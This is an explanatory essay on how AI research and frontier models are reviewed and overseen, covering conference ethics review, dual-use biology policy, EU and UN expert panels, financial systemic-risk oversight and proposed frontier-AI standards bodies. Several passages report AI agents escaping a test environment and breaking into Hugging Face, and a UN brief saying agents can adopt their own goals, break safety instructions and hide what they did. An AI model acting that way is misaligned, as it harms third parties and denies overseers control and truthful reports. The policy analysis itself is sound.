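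Specialist reviewers should do better than a form, but they depend on other people to send them the right papers. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the conference's technical reviewers referred 502 of that year's 13,321 submissions (3.8%) for ethics review. NeurIPS (2022) reported that they had referred 419 papers in the main part of the conference the year before, and that the organisers could find no ethical issue in at least 103 of them. The reviewers had also missed papers with clear problems, which the organisers found by searching for words such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". A search like this is unlikely to find systemic risk, because a paper on a slightly better way to rank job applicants, for example, may not contain any alarming words.

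The specialists also have little power. NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that the main programme committee alone decides which papers to accept. The reviewers advise the committee and suggest changes to authors. The committee rejects a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

### What authors do after a rejection

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) investigated whether ethical criticism changes the research itself. They studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers had raised ethical concerns about 2,498 papers between 2022 and 2026. The team found later public versions of 446 rejected or withdrawn papers and compared them with the earlier ones.

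The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 cases, and had mainly changed how they described the work in another 153. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing people's identities from the data or adding a safety test. The team also read the full reviews of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

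The 17% could be too low a measure of the reviews' influence, because the study could not count projects that authors had abandoned over a concern, and some concerns were probably mistaken, as some were at NeurIPS. It could also be too high, because authors may have made some of the 76 changes for other reasons. Only three of the 25 authors invited for an interview agreed, so the study has little evidence about their motives.

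This 17% is not directly comparable with the 58% of Stanford researchers who felt that the ESR had influenced their projects, because the 17% comes from reading papers and the 58% is self-reported. Timing probably still matters, since a consent form is easy to add before a study and may be impossible to add afterwards. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences review the ethics of a project early and require authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethical concerns when they submit the paper elsewhere.

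### The antibiotic study

These proposals would not have helped the reviewers of the antibiotic study described earlier, because the study needed no correction. The danger was that doctors would respond to its sound result by prescribing too many antibiotics.

The philosopher Thomas Ploug used the case to ask whether medical journals should publish all good research. Refusing to publish might help keep antibiotics effective, but it would leave patients without a treatment that works and hide the evidence from health authorities, who are best placed to decide which patients should get the drug.

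One journal's refusal may also fail to keep a study from being published. If five journals each had an independent 80% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The researchers could also post it online. The chance of acceptance elsewhere is a reason for journals to agree on common rules, such as the international code for editors that Schim van der Loeff and colleagues take from Ploug's article.

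Even with such a code, the best option would probably be to publish the study together with limits on prescribing, which an editor cannot impose. The editor could warn the health authorities before publication so that they have time to prepare. That may be the most useful thing a reviewer can do about a harm that comes from thousands of separate decisions.

### Dual-use research in biology

Biologists have more experience with findings that are dangerous to publish. Dual-use research is work that people could use for good or harm, such as a study of what makes a virus spread more easily. Unlike IRBs, the bodies that review it are supposed to consider how people might use the results.

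In May 2024 the White House issued a policy for institutions that receive federal money for this kind of research. It lists the pathogens and toxins it covers and the results that cause concern, such as making a disease more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The scientist in charge checks the project against the lists, and a committee at the institution confirms the assessment. If the project is covered, the funding agency must approve a plan to reduce the risk. Experiments that could produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic also need review at a higher level of government.

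In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. He also told agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful, until a new policy was ready. The order also called for a strategy for research without federal funding, which the government had found much harder to control.

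A case from Canada shows why the scope of review matters. In 2018, scientists at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Critics feared that the same method could recreate smallpox. A private drug company had paid for the work, but US policy would not have covered it even if it had taken place in the United States with federal money, because the policy then applied to 15 pathogens and toxins, and horsepox was not among them.

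Scientists can quickly check a list to see whether they need a review, and those who don't can skip it. But a list covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, so scientists also need to answer a broader question, such as what their work would enable other people to do. Stanford's form prompted the chemists to consider a similar question, and they found the danger in their own project. For systemic risk, reviewers would also need to ask how many people and organisations are likely to rely on the result. An ordinary hiring model could pose a systemic risk if many employers relied on it, but it would never appear on a list of dangerous technologies.

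### A gate for private AI development

Most frontier AI development undergoes none of these reviews, because companies fund it themselves and can keep the results secret. The reviews covered more of it in 2020. The longest impact statement that Ashurst and colleagues found, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, then its most advanced language model. If OpenAI had refused to write the statement, NeurIPS could have rejected the paper, but the company could still have sold access to the model. Companies may now keep their strongest models for internal use, which may leave outsiders with no paper or product to review.

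Companies can set up their own ethics committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that corporate AI labs tended to have more resources for this than universities, and that some had experimented with reviewing wider effects on society. But many labs kept their procedures and decisions secret and made outside experts sign strict non-disclosure agreements. The company also decides whether to follow the committee's advice. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) looks at how to help researchers inside companies assess the harm their work could do. Such help is useful even where nobody can stop a project.

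An outside review needs to control something else the company cannot do without, and the closest equivalent to a grant is computing power. A law could forbid a company from starting a very large training run until it had submitted a statement like Stanford's and an independent panel had responded. The EU AI Act already sets a computation threshold, but it does not require companies to get permission before training a model. A law could also require data centres to check for approval before supplying the computing power, but a company that owns its data centres would need an outside inspector.

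A review before training would come early enough to change the project, and it would cover models that the company never intends to release. However, nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists, so the panel would have to review the model again before the company used it internally, and once more before release, when the panel could use the results of safety tests. Each review would also take time, which is a reason to require it of every competitor by law.

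This would still miss the hiring example, where the models were small and no single use of them looked unusual. In that case, it may be best to require a vendor to get approval once its software makes decisions for more than a certain share of the employers or applicants in a market. By then the vendor would have records showing how often the same people were rejected, which no panel could have known when the project began. The reviewers could require the vendor to offer rejected applicants a different kind of assessment before it took on more customers.

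The disadvantage is that some people would already have been harmed by then, and employers might find the software hard to replace. A vendor could also try to stay below the limit by selling several models under different names, so the limit would have to cover shared components and data, such as pymetrics' game results, as well as whole models.

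## Panels that warn governments

Several standing bodies exist to warn governments about a whole field rather than a single study. They can take up a problem that nobody at any one company has noticed.

### The European Group on Ethics

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) has advised the European Commission since the 1990s. On 16 November 2026 it issued a joint statement on AI with the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, senior scientists who also advise the Commission. The statement appeared as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The Mechanism consists of the EGE, a support team called SAEGE and a secretariat, and it produces advice in five steps:

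1. Somebody requests advice, or the EGE takes up a subject on its own initiative.
2. The secretariat, which links the group to policymakers in the Commission, works out exactly what they need.
3. SAEGE gathers knowledge and analyses the ethical questions.
4. The EGE considers this material and makes policy recommendations.
5. The Mechanism delivers the advice, which the Commission can use in policy and legislation.

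Fost complained that consultation services never hear about the cases nobody brings to them. The EGE partly avoids this problem because it can start work without being asked. SAEGE also published its first "horizon scan", a search for issues that may need attention later, in October 2026. But the group has to divide its attention between AI and other subjects. Its other advice in 2026 was on the green transition, the value of nature and the combination of AI with neuroscience, and it is now working on ultra-processed foods.

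In the November statement, the two groups argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice for AI. They want the EU to enforce the AI Act fully and to resist outside pressure to weaken its laws. They also make recommendations on three subjects that matter for systemic risk:

- **Independent evaluation.** Europe should be able to evaluate AI systems without relying on the companies or the non-European actors that develop them. This would take more technical experts and its own testing infrastructure.
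- **Incident reporting.** Authorities should monitor AI continuously and learn from failures and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.
- **Pace.** Lower-risk applications may move faster. Deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards first.

Reversibility is a useful test because officials can use it to identify a risky product that looks harmless on its own. A hiring model is easy to withdraw while three employers use it, but much harder once 156 have dismissed the staff who used to read applications. An official who applied the test only before the first sale would miss this change.

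The Commission can disregard the EGE's advice without explaining why. The group can still influence policy, though slowly. In March 2018 it called for a common ethical and legal framework for AI, and the next month the Commission said its planned ethics guidelines would build on the group's work. The AI Act followed six years later, but many others had also argued for such a law, so the EGE should not get much of the credit.

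### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Act created a panel whose warnings have a legal effect. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The Commission says most of them work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society. The panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and can warn it by sending a "qualified alert".

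artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains how an alert works. The panel needs reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to give the facts, the reasons and the provider's contact details. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which obliges the provider to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

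The panel does not appear to have used this power. The Commission's accounts of its work up to late November 2026 mention no alert. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on AI models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Not issuing an alert may have been sensible, because the incidents were already public and an alert would have told the AI Office little new.

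An alert would have been more valuable a year earlier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts between August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and August 2026, when the Commission gained full powers to investigate. But the panel had no members for 10 of those 12 months.

The panel also has trouble getting evidence. If at least a third of its members agree, it can request a company's documents, but the request goes through the AI Office, which may refuse. So the panel may need the AI Office's help to gather facts for an alert meant to make the AI Office act. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

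The same report describes a gap in the law. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, but OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

The biggest limitation for systemic risk is that an alert concerns a particular model and its provider. Some of the panel's experts specialise in risks that emerge from whole systems, and its planned work includes "socio-technical" risks. The experts could describe the danger of many employers rejecting the same people, but they could not send a qualified alert about it unless they could trace the danger to a general-purpose model.

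### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader scope and no legal powers. The UN General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Its first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel must write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do, and it can also publish shorter briefs on new developments. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it could not examine AI that tracks nuclear submarines, the example discussed earlier.

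The UN Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), to governments in Geneva in July. The panel warned that when several AI agents interact, they can fail to coordinate, conflict or collude. It also showed how concentrated the industry is. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

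The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Part of the problem is that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share.

The panel took this last point from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that was already doing a similar job. Governments commissioned the series after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. Like the UN panel, the reports summarise research and leave policy to governments. Full reports came out in January 2025 and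 February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report alone.

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the EU's scientific panel. This overlap helps the three bodies share what they know, but it means governments should not treat agreement between them as three independent opinions.

On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, was able to pursue that goal and operated where nothing stopped it. He says a real system had now met all three conditions. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity.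 It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel warned that a local failure could spread between organisations and across borders, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

The panel produced this analysis in about two months, which is fast for an international body. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny for more speed is probably reasonable when warning about an event that could happen again.

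### Who influences the UN panel

The panel does not need UN approval for its findings, and no government can veto them. Its independence from industry is less certain. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he questions whether the panel can be insulated from those companies' influence. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

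Such ties give a government that dislikes a warning an excuse to ignore it. They do not show that the findings are wrong, and the September brief did criticize OpenAI. Excluding everyone with links to industry would also leave few people who have worked with the newest models.

A different criticism, made in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), is that the panel defines AI as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this definition will make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The definition does have that weakness, but the panel's report also states that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release are made inside private firms, so the report as a whole makes clear that people create AI.

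### Are consensus reports too slow?

Many people have proposed copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988 to give governments a shared scientific basis for climate policy. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes an organisation with similar standing that would also collect its own data. It would keep a standardised incident database and a register of the most consequential AI systems, bring together research on AI's effects and publish an annual report. It would also give employees a way to report harmful or illegal acts.

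*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) called for a UN-sponsored AI panel modelled on the IPCC, with a new assessment perhaps every six months. The existing UN panel had been meeting for three months by then, but Chatonsky wanted more than it offers, including shared infrastructure for testing models and agreed definitions of dangerous capability.

Critics usually object that such bodies are too slow for AI. Oweke notes that the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. Political disputes have made approval harder at the IPCC.

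A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would grow by the following factors between one report and the next:

| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
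| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times |
| 6 years | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times |

The bottom rows are not forecasts, since the trend may not last that long. But even a yearly report could be badly out of date about what AI can do before the next one appears.

The *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the UN panel existed, recommended that working groups report every six months and publish special reports on urgent matters. A council of 40 countries would approve the annual report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. A country that disagreed could add a footnote but could not delay publication. The experts would have no direct ties to industry or government, though they would regularly consult a council of companies.

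The UN went further and required no government approval, which saves time but may reduce the panel's influence, because governments find it harder to dispute a summary they have approved. Oweke argues that a panel too isolated from governments can become irrelevant to them. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed it. Morse and her colleagues' two-thirds rule looks like a good compromise for an annual report, but urgent briefs are better left to the experts.

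A panel that summarises published research cannot report what companies have not published, however fast it works. Speed also matters less for some of the facts most important to systemic risk. AI capabilities may change within months, but the number of employers that depend on one vendor, or banks that depend on one cloud provider, usually changes more slowly. A yearly report on such dependencies would still be useful if somebody had the data.

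### How finance watches the whole system

Financial regulators do have such data. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they mostly supervised banks one at a time. Suppose 20 banks each buy €1 billion of insurance against losses from the same insurer, which has €5 billion to pay claims. Each bank's supervisor sees a sensible precaution, and only someone who adds up the contracts can see that the insurer could not pay if all 20 banks claimed at once.

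The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to look for problems of this kind. Its voting members include the heads of the national central banks, the chairs of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, a member of the Commission and several independent scientists.

The Board relies mostly on data that banks already have to report to their supervisors. Its founding regulation entitles it to ask the supervisors for combined figures and, if these are not enough, to make a reasoned request for data on individual institutions. For derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, EU law requires both parties to report each contract to a central database that the Board can use. The Board can therefore map which institutions are exposed to which others, which no single bank could do.

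When the Board finds a serious danger, it can issue a warning, as it did in June 2026 about AI models that exploit software flaws. If it also wants to propose a remedy, it can make a recommendation, which needs a two-thirds majority. It addresses recommendations to the EU, to governments or to supervisors rather than to banks. The process then runs as follows:

1. The Board sets a deadline for a response.
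2. The recipient reports what it has done, or justifies doing nothing. This is the act-or-explain rule.
3. The Board assesses the response.
4. If the recipient has neither acted nor given an adequate reason, the Board informs the European Parliament, the Council and the relevant EU supervisory authority. It can also decide to make a recommendation public.

The Board cannot fine anybody, so the rule works mainly through embarrassment and the effort of writing down a reason. In November 2016 the Board warned eight countries about risks from house prices and household debt: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In September 2019 it judged that six of them had not dealt with the risks sufficiently and sent them recommendations. Austria received one in February 2022. The United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then, never did.

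Luxembourg's response shows what a recommendation can add. The Board asked it to create legal limits on mortgages and to use them. Luxembourg passed the necessary law in December 2019, and from January 2021 it capped most new mortgages at these shares of a property's value:

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| First-time buyers of a home to live in | 100% |
| Other buyers of a home to live in | 90% |
| Other buyers, such as landlords | 80% |

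Luxembourg did what the Board asked within about 16 months of the recommendation's publication, although it might have done so anyway. But its limit for first-time buyers is loose, since it lets them borrow the whole value of the home. An act-or-explain rule can make a government act, but the action may still be weak.

The Board is also slow. Almost three years passed between the warnings and the first recommendations, a delay that would do much more harm in AI than in housing. Central bank governors also vote on recommendations that may be addressed to their own countries, which may make them reluctant to criticise one another.

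### What AI panels lack

None of the AI bodies combines the Board's access to data with its right to an answer.

| Body | Data from companies | Must the recipient respond? |
|---|---|---|
| European Group on Ethics | No right to it | No |
| EU scientific panel | Can request it through the AI Office | An alert lets the Commission act |
| UN panel | No right to it | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No right to it | No |
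| European Systemic Risk Board | From supervisors, to whom banks must report | Yes, for recommendations |

An act-or-explain rule would be fairly easy to add. The EU could require the Commission to answer recommendations from the EGE and the scientific panel within, say, three months. The Commission could still disagree, but the European Parliament and the public would be able to examine its reasons.

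Getting data is the harder problem, because companies do not file standard reports on who depends on which model. The UN panel notes that no common standard exists for analysing how people use AI while protecting their privacy, and that the makers of downloadable models often cannot see how people use them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of AI incidents. These are useful for accidents, but the hiring example would probably never appear in one, because no single rejection looks like an incident.

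The register that Mulgan and his colleagues propose would suit that example better. It would select AI systems by how many people they affect, how long people interact with them and how much is at stake. The pymetrics software would be an obvious candidate, even if its models are small. The register would still need to record which customers use each system and which components the systems share. Companies would be reluctant to publish this information, so a public authority could hold the details in confidence and release only combined figures, as financial supervisors do.

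Someone would also have to check what companies report. In an open letter to EU leaders, three European research and advocacy groups pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. They also supported Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, through which major economies coordinate financial regulation.

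Finland and Norway are leading a similar effort to create an international body that would monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed their initiative, and the EU backs it. But American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the US government opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Without American cooperation, such a body would have to rely on what companies volunteered and what the EU and other large markets could demand as a condition of doing business there.

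## Standards bodies for frontier AI

Companies already volunteer for some outside audits of their practices against a written standard. Most existing AI standards concern how a company manages its own risks. In 2026 several people proposed a new kind of standards body that would write, and perhaps run, tests for the most capable models.

### What existing standards cover

In 2023, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for setting up a management system for AI in a company. The company decides which of its activities the system will cover, assigns responsibility for them, assesses the risks, chooses safeguards and audits itself. An outside auditor can then certify that it has done so. The standard does not set a maximum level of risk for all companies.

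The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes similar guidance, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The European standards for the AI Act will have more legal effect, because a company that follows them will be presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

More technical standards are being written. James Gealy, an engineer, is co-editing the European standard on AI risk management and editing an international standard on benchmarks and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards to find where they agree and differ.

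Certifying one company provides little information about risk across companies. All five employers in the hiring example could be certified. Each would record its own tool's error rate and decide whether to accept it, and the auditor would check that the employer had followed its own procedure. Nobody would have to ask which tool the other four used. The vendor might address this risk better, since ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for companies to assess effects on society. But the standard sets no limit on how many people a shared model may exclude from every employer that uses it.

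### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July 2026 the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American body that would test frontier models before release. It would work as follows:

1. AI companies would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford leading scientists and enough computing power. The federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
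2. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model above the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. All other models would be exempt.
3. Developers would give the body access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. At first they would do so voluntarily.
4. The body would test for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Government laboratories would help where national security was at stake.
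5. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.
6. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted a majority of the board to be independent and the body to start work before the end of the year.

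Starting with voluntary tests makes sense because nobody yet knows which tests predict danger. A compulsory test that measured the wrong thing could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. However, Hassabis gives no date for making the tests compulsory and does not say who would decide that they were good enough. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. The voluntary phase could still help if companies are in an assurance game, because each could learn from trusted test results how careful the others were. But if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a company would gain by skipping the tests.

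Thirty days may also be too short to find rare behaviour. If the testers give a model 3,000 tasks and never catch it deceiving them, they can be 95% confident only that it deceives people in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such tasks, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. A model that handled a million similar tasks a day could still deceive people up to 1,000 times a day. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use.

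Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter. Companies would help design the tests at first, and the body would later write secret ones so that developers could not train models to pass them. This would make the results more trustworthy, but a shared test, like a shared hiring model, repeats the same mistakes wherever it is used. If three companies each use their own test, and each test has an independent 20% chance of missing a certain flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%, compared with 20% if they all rely on one such test. Companies should therefore keep running their own tests too.

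A bigger gap is that the plan controls only release and deployment in the US market. A company that kept its strongest model for internal use might never have to submit it, though internal use can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### The executive order of June 2026

The government had already asked for early access to some models through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Developers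 can then choose to give the government access to these models 30 days before release and to share them early with selected operators of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft of the executive order proposed a 90-day period. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive, and then shortened the period. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses that the order does not require licensing or approval before a model is released.

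Hassabis kept the 30 days and the voluntary start but added biological threats, deception and a path to compulsory testing. He also wanted a body with settled procedures. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. So although the June testing order was voluntary, a company that ignored the government's concerns could still lose the right to sell its model.

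*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models, was an obvious place for this work. OpenAI had proposed strengthening CAISI in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's (2026) comments on the proposal. But the administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and Kahn reports that his successor resigned in July after about three months.

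### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis's plan drew support from competitors and from some opponents of regulation. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who used to lead White House AI policy, thought it better than direct government regulation. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

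The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Sources told The Information, a technology news site, that this happened after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed the order, according to a detailed account in Chinese by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump directly against a standards body, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

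OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea for a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

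SAFA would have four tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a company deploys a model;
- setting rules for how companies report safety and security incidents;
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- deciding what qualifications outside auditors need.

The third task could be valuable because a common standard could replace the "may consider" wording of many company frameworks with definite triggers. But companies that write the standard together may settle on whatever the least willing of them will accept.

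In late September the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the tests frontier models need. The group also had not decided who could join. It did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough.

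| | June order | Hassabis's plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who oversees it** | The government runs it | Federal government | Nobody outside the industry |
| **What it tests** | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biology, deception and other dangers | Undecided whether it will test |
| **Access before release** | Voluntary, 30 days | Up to 30 days, voluntary at first | Not announced |
| **Power to block a release** | None | Later, in the US market | None announced |

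Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports did not explain how the authority (SAFA) would enforce its standards. The people being discussed to lead it included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. The group also considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a scientific adviser, but it had not approached everyone on its list.

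No launch appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026, though the companies' own timetable still allows for one. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have each made agreements with outside evaluators who work inside the company.

### How independent is FINRA?

Both Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body funded mostly by the firms it regulates. It oversees American stockbrokers and brokerage firms, makes rules for them, and enforces those rules through inspections, fines and expulsions.

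The makeup of FINRA's board and supervision by the SEC limit the firms' influence. Members from outside the industry must outnumber industry members on the board, and the SEC approves changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they cannot escape its oversight by leaving.

Kahn cites several complaints that FINRA is too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of millions of dollars than to follow the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it did not label any in the first year. SLCG, an economic consultancy, identified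 at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it is not neutral, and it worked from public information. Bennett's criticism is stronger evidence because he ran the enforcement he describes. But these complaints do not show that industry funding caused the leniency. Tax-funded agencies can be lenient too, and Kahn cites no comparison of the two kinds of agency.

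His point about fines applies to AI. Suppose a company saves $10 million by skipping a required test and has a one in four chance of getting caught. Following the rule is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $40 million. If skipping the test also lets the company release a model a month before its competitors, it could gain far more than $10 million, and a private body would struggle to collect a fine large enough to deter it.

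SAFA would be funded like FINRA but would lack the two features that give FINRA its authority. No regulator like the SEC would oversee it, and no law would require a company to join or stay. A member that disliked a decision could leave and face only some bad publicity.

### Five unresolved questions

In July, when a federally supervised body still looked likely, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the FINRA model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They described five problems that the body's designers would have to solve.

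The first is independence. They compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that wanted to sell bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds' safety, so an agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers. Agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. FINRA's outside majority is meant to prevent this kind of influence, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the outside members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually stops putting the public first.

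The comparison with rating agencies fits some designs better than others. Banks could take their business away from a strict rating agency, but a single compulsory testing body would have no competitors. SAFA, however, would certify outside auditors, and if each AI company could choose and pay its own, an auditor known to be strict might get less work. SAFA could avoid this by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a common fund.

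Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's second concern is national security. An AI testing body would learn how to carry out cyberattacks with unreleased models, whereas FINRA's inspections never produce military secrets. Its access to every frontier company would also make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. If intelligence agencies take too much control of the body in response, it could become an extension of them without the usual safeguards, but if it avoids sensitive subjects, an enemy may discover a dangerous capability first.

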